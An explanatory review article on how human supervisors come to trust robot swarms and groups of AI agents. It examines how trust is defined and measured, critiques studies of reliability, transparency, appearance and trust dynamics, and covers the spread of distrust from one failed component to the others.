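# How people judge the trustworthiness of machine swarms and large groups of AI agents

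## Swarms, trust and trustworthiness

A swarm is a group of machines whose joint behaviour comes from local rules and local communication, with no central controller. Engineers have used small robots and drones to copy ants, starlings and fish, which build, turn and travel together without a leader. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, list search and rescue, surveillance, farming and space exploration among the possible uses. Hardly any swarm does such a job yet. According to *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), the field has worked mostly with simulations and small robots with limited sensing and computing power, and has seen no widespread commercial use.

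Even a swarm that runs itself usually has a supervisor, a person who watches the group of machines and can accept, correct or stop what it does. A supervisor can look at a single robot's record to decide whether to trust it, but no one member's record is enough to decide whether to trust a swarm. A similar problem arises in a many-instance deployment, where many copies of one or a few AI models run at the same time and can affect one another.

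### A flock that nobody plans

The standard example of a swarm comes from computer animation. Scripting the path of every bird in a flock is tedious and error-prone, so Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them.

Ten drones fly over a field, all following the same rules. Each has its own sensors and computer and responds only to the few drones nearest to it. They start out facing different directions. A drone on the edge steers inwards because all its neighbours are on one side. As it gets near them, it matches their heading, and if one comes too close it veers away, because avoiding collisions takes priority over everything else. After a while all ten are flying together in a direction that nobody chose. When the leftmost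 drone meets a tree, it swerves right. The drones beside it swerve too, to avoid it and match its new heading, and their neighbours follow a moment later, so the whole flock goes around the tree even though most of the drones never sensed it.

The code of any one drone contains nothing about the flock bending. Researchers call such a pattern emergent behaviour, meaning a group pattern that arises from the members' interaction and is not in any member's program. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) also requires that an observer find the pattern interesting by some measure, and Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, describe how researchers have long tied emergence to the observer's surprise. Surprise seems a poor requirement, because flocking is still emergent when the observer has watched it a hundred times.

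Real drones can also flock using Reynolds's principles. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) described how to apply them to machines with their own computers and sensors. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reported the first decentralised flock of up to ten multi-rotor drones to fly stably outdoors.

A more recent outdoor experiment shows how much a swarm's behaviour depends on how its members interact. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small quadcopters, each of which reacted to only two neighbours. They set how strongly each drone turned to match its neighbours' headings (alignment) and how strongly it turned towards them (attraction). They held attraction at 0.5 and varied alignment between 0.025 and 0.4. At low alignment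 the drones stayed in a loose cluster but pointed in different directions, while at high alignment they flew as a school on one heading. The change happened within a narrow band, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors, where the agreement among headings also fluctuated most.

In simulation the band was lower, at 0.05 to 0.075, which Verdoucq and colleagues attribute mainly to their simplified model of the drone. The field data were limited and one setting inside the band broke the trend, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it is hard to dismiss the general result that ten fully working drones running the same program can form either of two quite different groups, depending on one number.

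### Fleets, led teams and copies that never meet

A drone light show can look much like a flock of birds from the ground. Vega and Nowzari put a picture of a murmuration of starlings beside one of a show in which drones form the image of a bird. They report that engineers tend to call any successful coordination a swarm, while biologists and psychologists insist that the light show is not one. They propose deciding whether something is a swarm by the process that generates its behaviour rather than by how the behaviour looks.

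By that standard, the drones in a typical light show are a centrally controlled fleet. Software plans every path beforehand, and each drone flies its own path regardless of what its neighbours do. If the drones form a bird with a crooked wing, the operators can check the script for the error.

A team of AI agents under a lead agent is also controlled from a centre, though less tightly. The lead receives the task, divides it among the other agents and combines their results. Those agents may have a lot of freedom in how they work, so the lead cannot predict every step as light-show software can. Still, the instructions come from the lead, so a supervisor who wants to know why the team did something can start by reading them.

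Copies of a model can behave alike without exchanging anything. If a thousand people talk to separate copies at once, all thousand copies may make the same mistake on the same afternoon, because they share their training and so react alike to similar questions. This can look like coordination. Vega and Nowzari's example of the annual Ducky Derby in Chicago also fits this case: more than 75,000 rubber ducks go down the river in what looks like a flock, but mostly the current moves them. Such copies are not a many-instance deployment, since none can affect another, but they would become one if they could all write in a shared file.

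The definitions are harder to apply when a group has no appointed leader but some members begin to give orders. Suppose forty copies of a model work on one program through a shared message board, and after an hour three of them are assigning jobs to the other thirty-seven, which do them. According to *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017), a swarm has no command hierarchy, just as an ant colony has no "brain" ant. By that definition, the group stopped being a swarm when the thirty-seven began to obey. Yet the hierarchy is a clear case of emergent behaviour, because it arose from the copies' exchanges and nobody wrote it into any of them.

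These judgments are compatible, because one is about how the group works now and the other is about how it came to work that way. The group was a swarm, its members' interactions produced a hierarchy, and it now works like a team with leaders. Unlike in an ordinary team, no one appointed those leaders, so the supervisor may not know which members to watch.

Influence alone does not turn a swarm into a led team. In the flock that Verdoucq and colleagues flew, every drone adjusts to two influential neighbours, but no one would call that taking orders. A fair test is to silence the three copies. If the others carry on from what they find on the board, the three were merely influential. If work stops until new orders come, they were in command. If three other copies take over within minutes, the supervisor is dealing with a hierarchy that survives the loss of its leaders. Many real cases would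 fall in between, with orders that reach only some members or that members follow half the time, and there it matters more who follows whom than what the group is called.

### Four terms that come apart

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, use a similar definition from research on organisations, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Much work on machines uses Lee and See's (2004) definition, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. This differs slightly, because a person can think well of a system and still be unwilling to depend on it. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found more variation across the literature, with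 researchers treating trust as a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a form of confidence and even as reliance itself.

Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a recommendation or letting the system run without intervening. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance, whatever anyone believes about it. It varies with what the person needs. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate. A novice who would do worse alone might reasonably find that good enough, while an expert might ask for 95%. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness.

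Trust and trustworthiness can change separately, as an invented example shows. A supervisor watches a swarm of drones search a hillside for a missing walker. The swarm marks strips of ground as clear, and in good weather 90 of every 100 marks are right. The supervisor expects roughly that accuracy, accepts most marks and sends a ground team to recheck a few.

- Fog comes in and only 70 marks in 100 are right, but nothing on the display shows it. Trustworthiness has fallen, while trust and reliance are where they were.
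- The weather is good again, and the ground team leaves for another emergency. The supervisor now accepts every mark, having no one to send. Reliance has risen on its own.
- With the ground team still away, a colleague mentions that a similar flock missed a child last year. The supervisor becomes less willing to depend on the drones and goes on accepting every mark for want of an alternative. Only trust has changed, and the match with trustworthiness is worse for it.

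Calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness, so it can't change unless at least one of them does. It can stay the same when both change. For example, if fog reduces the swarm's accuracy to 70 correct marks in 100, and the display shows the fog so that the supervisor comes to expect 70, trust and trustworthiness have both fallen but still match.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust in automated vehicles* that trust influences reliance but is different from it and does not determine it. Workload and lack of time also push people towards accepting what a machine offers.

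Schlicker and colleagues find that "calibrated trust" is used to mean a match between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy it seems, a match between trust and some property such as accuracy, or correct behaviour, where the person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. A supervisor could behave correctly by luck. Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an accurate judgement from a justified one. The supervisor in the example of the unseen fog used every available sign properly but was still badly calibrated. A better display would help in that case, but a warning against overtrust would not.

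### What the measures catch and what they miss

Nobody can observe trust directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty ways to measure it indirectly, from questionnaires to brain scans.

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Researchers usually write their own, often with a single question on how much the participant trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare. The most popular published scale is a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it mixes items about trustworthiness ("The system has integrity"), trust ("I can trust the system") and familiarity, although a person can trust a wholly unfamiliar system. Kohn and colleagues report evidence that the checklist is biased towards positive answers. Questionnaires given during a task also interrupt it, so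 Hussein and Abbass rule them out for tracking trust during a real mission. Those given at the end depend on the participant's memory.

Trust changes over time, so a single questionnaire can give different results depending on when people answer it. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But stable trust is not necessarily well calibrated, because the drivers' understanding of the system no longer included limits they had read about but never encountered on the road.

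Researchers can measure reliance without questioning participants, by counting how often people accept a recommendation or leave the machine in control. But the count doesn't show why they did so. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may behave identically in relying on a system, even though one thinks it highly trustworthy and the other thinks it is not. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several studies in which people's stated trust didn't match their behaviour, though other studies have found the two closely related. Averaging also hides when people chose not to rely on the system. In an example from Kohn and colleagues, four acceptances and one refusal become a "trust rate" of 0.8, which omits the moment of the refusal, possibly the most informative part of the record.

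Response times are hard to interpret because both fast and slow responses can suggest trust. Quickly following a system's recommendation suggests trust, but so does reacting slowly to an alarm on a task the machine was supposed to handle, because the person had stopped paying attention. The evidence for this slowing is mixed, and people also react slowly when they are tired or busy.

Eye-tracking records how often and how long people look at the part of the display where the machine is working, and researchers treat more looking as a sign of less trust. It works continuously without interrupting people, and Walker and colleagues cite a driving study in which it was closely related to reported trust. But it needs a distinct area of the display to count glances at, and Kohn and colleagues note that people with too little to do may check a machine simply for stimulation. Glances at a flock are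 also ambiguous, because someone looking at the middle of the screen could be checking one drone or the shape of the whole flock.

Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with questionnaires, and advise against using heart rate or skin conductance as a main measure until they are better validated. This seems right. As a rough rule for any swarm experiment, measuring reliance alone doesn't show why people relied on the swarm, and people might not act on the answers they give in a questionnaire.

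### Trust in what, exactly?

All of these measures assume that the person and the experimenter have the same thing in mind. That assumption is mostly safe with one machine, but when the question "do you trust it?" is about a group, "it" may mean a member, the whole group, the rules the members follow or the people who made them. The answer can differ for each.

A swarm's trustworthiness can differ from that of its members. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) lists what makes swarms robust: the members are much alike, there is no central controller to fail, and the group reorganises itself when conditions change. So one drone with a bad battery may be untrustworthy while the flock as a whole is still trustworthy. The opposite happened in the outdoor flights, where ten sound drones with a low alignment setting never formed a school. A supervisor who had inspected and trusted every drone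 would still have had no reason to expect the flock to hold a heading.

A supervisor who judges a swarm by its rules also has to consider its size and the conditions it operates in. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled the simulated flock from ten drones to twenty, keeping the same kind of drone and the same rules, the larger flock needed a substantially stronger alignment setting for the drones' headings to agree as closely. A good record with ten drones therefore does not automatically show that twenty can be trusted.

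Most people who depend on a system have never tested it, so their trust in it can depend on what they think of its makers. Schlicker and colleagues argue that trust in a system often results from trust in other people and institutions, such as the designers who document it and the bodies that certify it. Some of the 19 items in Körber's Trust in Automation scale are about the developers' intentions, and researchers sometimes report a single score for all 19. A person who admires the company but doubts the drones could then get the same score as someone with the opposite views.

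Walker and colleagues advise researchers to define the specific trustee or group of trustees before measuring trust. This is especially important in swarm research because questionnaires written for one machine refer to "the system", and a participant watching a swarm shown as thirty dots has to decide what that means. The choice probably depends on how much the dots look like a single thing, a quality psychologists call entitativity. If half the participants rate the whole swarm and half rate its worst drone, the average doesn't measure trust in either.

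## What makes people trust a swarm

People can decide whether to depend on a swarm based on its results, how it looks in motion, or what it tells them about its actions and the reasons for them. Results ought to matter most, and with robots in general they seem to. Hussein and Abbass cite a meta-analysis in which a robot's performance contributed more to trust than any other factor. But they also describe evacuation experiments in which people followed a robot's instructions even when it sent them to the exit by a roundabout route, so good results alone can't explain trust.

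A swarm's results can also be harder to judge than a single robot's. If thirty robots have found forty targets in three minutes, the supervisor may not know whether that is good, because it depends on how many targets there were and how many a better swarm would have found. Supervisors may then judge the swarm by whatever they can see.

### A more reliable swarm and a less careful supervisor

The clearest evidence on how a swarm's results affect trust comes from *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020). Thirty-two people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions, in which the drones look for targets to collect. The swarm used what the drones had sensed to recommend whether to collect each potential target. The researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were.

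Hussein and colleagues wanted to know whether reliability changes reliance by changing trust, because earlier experiments had given contradictory answers. They used a mediation analysis, which tests whether trust rises with reliability and whether trust helps to predict reliance once reliability is taken into account. They found a significant effect through trust and concluded that trust is more than a by-product of the interaction. The conclusion is plausible, but they controlled only reliability and measured trust, so something else that grows with reliability, such as a habit of pressing "accept", could be affecting both trust and reliance.

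When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. People who trust a swarm more accept more of its recommendations, including the wrong ones, unless something marks them as wrong. Checking also seems less worthwhile when mistakes are rare. Reliability had no significant effect on response time, so there is no sign that people missed errors simply by answering faster. However, a more reliable swarm makes fewer errors to reject, so the drop in correct rejections is evidence of overtrust only if people rejected a smaller share of the wrong recommendations, not just a smaller number.

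An invented example shows how less careful checking can offset most of the benefit of a more reliable swarm. A swarm gives 100 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. The supervisor knows it is unreliable, checks carefully and catches 30 of the errors, missing 10. Engineers then improve the swarm so that only 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong. The supervisor checks less carefully and catches 3, missing 7.

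| Invented case | Wrong recommendations per 100 | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable swarm, careful supervisor | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Improved swarm, relaxed supervisor | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Improved swarm in fog, supervisor still relaxed | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The swarm's errors fall from 40 to 10, but the number the supervisor accepts falls only from 10 to 7, because the supervisor now catches three errors in ten instead of three in four. At the earlier rate, only two or three would have got through.

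This doesn't mean the improvement was a mistake, because with ten errors in 100, even a supervisor who rejected nothing would accept no more errors than before. A relaxed supervisor probably also rejects fewer good recommendations. The danger is that conditions may change. If fog makes 40 recommendations wrong again and the supervisor still catches three errors in ten, 28 get through, nearly three times as many as with the original swarm.

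The supervisor's trust could have been perfectly calibrated before the fog, but knowing that ten in 100 recommendations are wrong doesn't help the supervisor identify which ones.

### Information that helps people say no

The same three researchers ran another experiment, also with 32 participants, in which they varied the swarm's transparency as well as its reliability. People who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. But people with more reliability-based trust correctly rejected fewer recommendations, while people with more transparency-based trust correctly rejected more.

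A swarm's good record gives a supervisor the same reason to accept every recommendation, while information about a particular recommendation can help the supervisor tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the display shows that eight drones saw one target clearly, while only one drone saw another, through smoke. A supervisor whose trust is based on this information has a reason to accept the first target and look again at the second.

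The researchers concluded that swarms need transparency for people to take part in decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. That seems right, since supervisors are most likely to stop catching errors when a swarm is highly reliable. However, the findings are correlations among 32 people. Careful participants may have both got more out of the extra information and rejected more errors, in which case transparency would explain only part of the correlation.

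Trust was associated with faster responses in one experiment, while reliability had no significant effect on response times in the other. Both findings can be true, because two people watching the same swarm can trust it to different degrees, and samples of 32 can easily miss a small effect.

Transparency concerns the system's own state, reasons and plans, so giving people more information does not always make a system more transparent. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied information about what the swarm was looking for. They recruited 120 people online to direct a small simulated swarm searching a park for casualties. The drones sent back low-quality pictures, and the participant decided whether each showed a casualty or a decoy such as a tree or an animal. One group had only these pictures,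 while the other could also send a drone to take a sharper one, which took time. Everyone did two eight-minute scenarios, one with eight targets and one with twelve.

| | Low-quality pictures only | Option of sharper pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload score | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Targets classified | 720 | 656 |
| Share classified correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

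People with the option used it for 47% of the targets they classified. They trusted the swarm more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. The statistical test seems to have treated the 240 questionnaires as independent, although each person filled in two, so the evidence for the difference in trust is weaker than the sample of 120 people suggests. The number of targets in a scenario had no significant effect on trust.

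Abioye and colleagues describe the two groups' overall performance as similar, but that result depends heavily on their scoring, which gave speed twice the weight of accuracy. This weighting seems hard to justify in a search for casualties, since the group with sharper pictures dismissed 34 fewer people who needed help. The researchers do note that accuracy may deserve priority when rescue teams are scarce, because a team sent to a false alarm arrives later at a real emergency.

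The paper attributes the better impression of the swarm to a feeling of having more control and better tools. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations, because the second group had better information, an extra choice and a swarm that could do more. The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance on a swarm's judgement, because participants classified every picture themselves, with no judgement from the drones. The pictures came from a prepared database.

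### When a swarm's looks count

The evidence that people's trust in a swarm depends on its appearance comes mainly from one group of researchers and one simulator. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) had people remotely steer a simulated swarm during a search. Trust ratings during the task followed the swarm's physical characteristics more closely than its performance. The most important characteristics were how well the robots' headings aligned and how sparsely they were spread. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, which added swarms that steered themselves. Their explanation is that people can't clearly perceive how well a swarm is performing.

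That explanation needs qualifying, because the simulator displayed the number of targets found. Participants probably had no standard for judging that number. A swarm pointing in six directions looks wrong to anyone, but without a standard, people can't tell whether finding forty targets is good or bad.

A further experiment shows how weak the link with performance can be, and also how easily control can get mixed up with it. In Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, 20 paid participants with no experience of swarms supervised 32 simulated robots looking for 100 hidden targets among obstacles. Each person did three five-minute trials at each of three levels of autonomy:

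- Under manual control, the participant drew a line on the screen to give the flock a heading. The robots could avoid obstacles but couldn't get out of a dead end by themselves.
- Under autonomous control, a search algorithm chose the headings and the participant only watched.
- Under mixed control, the participant could switch between the two. If finds stayed low, the system recommended a switch and then made it after a countdown unless the participant acted.

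Participants rated their trust on a slider from −10 to +10, with a prompt every 30 seconds. The average rating was 5.1 under manual control, 4.0 under mixed control and 2.6 under autonomous control. Nam and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people disliked being shut out of decisions. But the swarm also found the most targets under manual control, averaging 74, against 66 under mixed and 56 under autonomous control, so people could just as well have trusted the swarm more when it did better. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A fair test would need an algorithm that searches as well as the participants do.

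There is some evidence against the simple version of the performance explanation. Within each level of control, trust was barely correlated with the current number of finds. The average correlation was slightly negative under manual and mixed control and 0.14 under autonomous control, which would account for about 2% of the variation. Nam and colleagues stress that the link was stronger when people only watched, and suggest that a lighter workload left them more attention for the results. They found a similar pattern within mixed control, where the correlation was 0.27 while the algorithm was steering and not significant while the participant was. Earlier work on automation, by contrast, had suggested that people lose awareness when a machine takes over. But even with a correlation of 0.27, most of the changes in trust came from something else.

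Under mixed control, trust averaged 1.9 when participants switched modes themselves and 4.0 when they let the countdown do it. Participants almost never switched without a recommendation, so in both cases they had usually seen the same warning about low performance, and those who trusted less switched before the countdown ended. This is decent evidence that low trust leads people to intervene, although the number of times a person switched was unrelated to their overall trust.

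The swarm's appearance at those moments was less consistent. Under manual control, people made short corrections to the heading when the robots were less aligned and closer together than usual, but under mixed control they did so when the robots were more aligned and further apart. If appearance works as a cue to trust, how people interpret it seems to depend on who is steering. The differences were also often small, and the researchers tested their significance on over a million time steps, recorded 60 times a second from only 20 people. With so many records, almost any difference is statistically significant.

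*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) concludes that a swarm's performance and reliability drive trust, while its motion does not. In 20 trials at an automated cloakroom in Bristol, novice users dealt with a swarm that moved either in a grid-like way or in a more organic, adaptive way. The researchers kept performance equal and used questionnaires and eye-tracking. Motion did change how predictable people thought the swarm was.

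The study's design doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. If performance is the same in both conditions, comparing them can show whether motion matters but not whether performance does, so the evidence for the claim about performance has to come from what participants reported. With 20 trials, the study would also reliably detect only a large effect of motion. A safer conclusion is that changing how the swarm moved didn't alter trust very much when it did its job equally well.

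The Bristol researchers and Nam and colleagues reached seemingly contradictory results about whether a swarm's appearance affects trust, but they studied different aspects of appearance. The Bristol researchers deliberately varied the style of motion. In the search experiments by Nam and colleagues, nobody set the robots' alignment, which changed as the flock turned, met obstacles and responded to commands. Scattered robots may not be following the heading, so an operator has some reason to trust them less. Alignment is therefore partly a sign of whether control is working, while a grid-like path through a cloakroom is more a matter of style.

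The users also differed in how easily they could judge results. In a cloakroom, it is obvious whether the right coat comes back, but the search operators had a running count and no clear idea of what a good count would be. This suggests that people rely more on appearance when they can't judge results, which would reconcile the findings. No experiment here tests this directly. A direct test would have to vary performance and appearance separately, and make the results easy to judge for some participants and hard for others.

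A swarm's appearance may also give people information. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, by Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, treats predictability as one part of transparency, along with interpretability and explainability. By that account, the Bristol swarm's motion told people something about what it would do next, or at least gave them that impression. People may not have predicted its behavior any better, though, and a swarm that only seems predictable could encourage trust it doesn't deserve.

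### How trust rises and falls

Trust changes during a mission in ways that averages don't show. In March 2025 Williams, Chapman and Manzie proposed a framework for asymmetric trust in robot swarms, meaning trust that responds differently to good and bad performance. It describes a loop in which the robots' performance changes the supervisor's trust, that trust affects how the supervisor intervenes, and the intervention changes what the robots do. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues then fitted a model of the trust part of the loop to data from 51 people.

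The model starts from the common idea that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain. A single linear equation can't describe that, because a success and a failure of equal size would move trust by equal amounts. So the model switches between equations, depending on whether performance is above or below a threshold. In its simplest form, each equation is:

*new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G*

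Trust runs from 0 to 100. *A* sets how much trust carries over from one step to the next, *B* sets how strongly performance changes it, and *G* is a constant added at each step. All three have one value for poor performance and another for good. Near the ends of the scale, extra rules keep trust within range.

Performance here means the recent rate of finding survivors minus a baseline that represents what the supervisor has come to expect. In the published formula, the baseline is half the average rate since the search began, so a swarm that finds survivors at a steady rate scores above zero. If a swarm quickly finds 27 of 30 survivors and then nobody for two minutes, it scores below zero, and the model predicts that trust will usually fall, even though only three survivors were left to find.

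An example with invented numbers shows the asymmetry. *A* is 1 and *G* is 0, so that only performance matters, and *B* is 1 for good performance and 3 for poor. Trust starts at 60. Four moments at a performance of +2 raise it by 2 each, to 68. Four moments at −2 then lower it by 6 each, to 44. The good and bad spells were equally long and equally strong, but the supervisor's trust is now 16 points lower than at the start and will need eight more moments at +2 to return to 60.

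To find the real values, Williams and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated search for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring whose width the participant chose. A wider ring covered ground faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, in steps of five points, and the simulation paused if they hadn't reported for 45 seconds. They could also do subtraction problems to add to their score. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

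They sorted people into three groups by how quickly their trust adjusted:

- The "ambivalent" group, 59.2% of participants, adjusted at about the same speed in good and bad spells. Even so, a shortfall in performance moved their trust about 2.7 times as much as an equally large surplus.
- The "pessimistic" group, 32.6%, adjusted about four times as fast in bad spells as in good ones.
- The "optimistic" group, about 8%, adjusted faster in good spells.

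These percentages fit 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, rather than 51, so the optimistic group is very small. The pessimistic group's fitted values of *B* are negative, which means that better performance on its own slightly lowers trust. People are unlikely to think this way. The measure of performance probably explained little about these participants, and the difference in speed reflected something else.

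The grouping still helped with prediction. In the second session, the group models' worst errors were smaller than those of a single model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the worst errors were even smaller than with models fitted to individuals, probably because the individual models had been fitted to quirks of the first session that didn't recur. Using trust from the previous two moments, rather than only the last one, made little difference to the predictions.

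There is fair evidence that many people react more strongly to bad news than to good, and that a noticeable minority does not. It is less certain how far this applies to swarms, because the robots kept a ring formation whose centre followed a set path, so participants saw little of the emergent behaviour that makes a swarm hard to judge.

Performance is also the model's only changing input. If people base their trust on alignment and spread, as Nam and colleagues argue, such a model won't capture this. Their own 2020 model instead describes trust as a series of states that include the factors they found to affect it. It learns from operators' behaviour what they seem to be aiming for, and uses that to predict trust. Compared with an existing model, it reduced prediction error by up to 39.6% under manual control, 36.5% under mixed control and 28.8% under autonomous control.

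*A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* describes another model, which combines the trust a person anticipates with corrections from feedback. On data from the 2018 experiment with 20 people, it predicted trust better than methods like the one Nam and colleagues used. These models were based on different data, so their success can't show whether performance or appearance predicts trust better. A model can also accurately predict how a person will move a slider without explaining why they move it.

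### The decisions professionals would keep

Participants in these simulations lost nothing when the swarm failed. People whose work involves real fires, stock and bridges may think differently about depending on one. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 37 such people: 23 from fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain, eight from organisations that store goods, and six bridge inspectors. The researchers explained swarm robotics and described imagined uses for the participants to discuss. The participants had not used these machines at work, and they were giving their opinions to people who develop them. Their answers show what kind of dependence they would consider, but can't show how they would behave.

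Most participants were willing to let a swarm gather information. Firefighters liked robots that locate casualties, map a building or relay radio messages, but were much less willing to let robots put out the fire. Their examples of what could go wrong included a robot opening a window and feeding the fire with fresh air. In the questionnaire after the discussion, 15 participants chose semi-autonomous robots, which do some tasks themselves but remain subject to human decisions.

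People in the other professions were also reluctant to leave judgement to a swarm. Charity shop staff would let one sort donations but not price them, because a price depends on fashion, brand and a feeling for what an item is worth. Museum staff doubted that robots could describe objects well enough. Bridge inspectors wanted to judge defects themselves, by touching the structure and tapping it with a hammer to listen for hollow areas. They also said that a defect's severity depends on how it has changed, which a swarm could not assess without records of earlier inspections.

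These people wanted more than good results. Firefighters asked for stored, timestamped data that investigators could examine after an incident, and for clear information rather than everything the robots had sensed. A large retailer rejected the proposed storage swarm outright because it would not always know where things were and why, and preferred its centrally controlled robots. One space industry representative thought swarms were too unpredictable for missions where a mistake could be critical, while another thought that enough development and testing could make them trustworthy.

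One firefighter said of reliability that "the first time it fails that's it", which resembles the pessimistic pattern in the model by Williams and colleagues. Another warned that the service could not accept the risk of robots saving people a thousand times and then losing a building or a life. These worries are partly about blame. A supervisor may believe a swarm is right more often than people are and still refuse to depend on it, because someone will have to answer for any failure.

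People who make the final decision may still rely on the swarm. A firefighter who uses a swarm's map to choose which room to search is depending on the swarm. In the experiment by Hussein and colleagues, people made the final decision on every target but still rejected fewer errors when the swarm was more reliable. People may also lack the time to check a swarm's work. Several bridge inspectors expected a swarm to flag more possible defects than they could check before the inspection ended.

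## Trust in the whole and trust in its members

Failures in a drone swarm are usually partial. One drone stalls or drops out of formation while the rest carry on, and the supervisor has to decide whether to keep relying on the others. Supervisors with component-specific trust judge each machine on its own record, while those with system-wide trust treat the machines as a unit, so one member's failure lowers their trust in all of them.

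Psychologists call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect or the contagion effect, and usually treat it as a bias. But it can be reasonable, depending on what caused the failure. If a drone crashes because of a software bug, people have good reason to doubt other drones running the same software, but they wouldn't if it had crashed because it hit a bird.

### One bad gauge

The early evidence favoured component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or by hand. One subsystem sometimes failed to act while the other two worked perfectly, and people's trust in one could change without affecting their trust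 in the others.

Keller and Rice reached the opposite result in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered people's trust in a perfect aid on the other. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out two weaknesses in this experiment. The sample was small and came from one university, and the unreliable aid made up half the system because there were only two gauges.

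Rice and Geels addressed the second weakness in 2010 by using four gauges, so that three perfect aids worked beside the faulty one. They also dropped the flying task, which might have kept people too busy to track each aid's record, and varied how much information and feedback people got. The extra information improved performance, but in almost every condition people still used the perfect aids as if the faulty aid's errors counted against them. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark found the effect again with eight gauges and one aid that was right 70% of the time. It was stronger when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults, perhaps because people notice a false alarm as it happens.

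These experiments are the best evidence that system-wide trust is a bias, since participants had the chance to learn that the other aids were right. System-wide trust can also hurt performance considerably. In a flight simulation that Lopez and colleagues cite, people who adopted it did worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones.

However, people in these experiments did distinguish between machines. Lopez and colleagues report that trust usually falls less in the reliable components than in the faulty one. In one experiment they describe, feedback on every component stopped people from trusting them all equally, but the faulty one still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Lopez and colleagues count any such spread as system-wide trust. By that standard, someone whose trust falls by forty points in a faulty gauge and by two in the other gauges has system-wide trust, so the effect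 is easy to find. It would be more useful to know how much trust falls in the reliable components compared with the faulty one.

### Distrust that reaches the chief executive

Rice and colleagues found the broadest version of the effect in experiments about an imaginary flight. Participants read that, partway through a four-hour journey, an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot then announces that the automation behind the masks has failed and there is no emergency. A control group read about the same flight without the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen from −3 to +3. Among 94 Americans recruited online, those who read about the failure trusted the other devices less as well.

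In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave a similar scenario to 392 people in the United States and India, and also asked about trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. In both countries, the failed masks lowered trust in the people as well as the machines. Americans gave more extreme ratings with or without the failure. Emotion partly explained the link between the failure and the ratings.

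Rice and colleagues repeated their experiment with 120 people and a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is nearly full. In both experiments, the only characteristic that predicted how much trust people lost was how negatively they said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 15% to 21% of the variation. But people answered that question after reading the scenario, so a strong reaction to the failure may have influenced their answers.

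The flight is weaker evidence of bias than the gauges. Participants knew nothing about how well the other devices worked, and although the researchers treated the devices as independent, a passenger has no reason to. The same airline maintains the masks, the flaps and the landing gear. If its masks drop for no reason, it may be careless with the rest, so it is reasonable to doubt the maintenance manager. Losing trust in the flight attendants is harder to justify.

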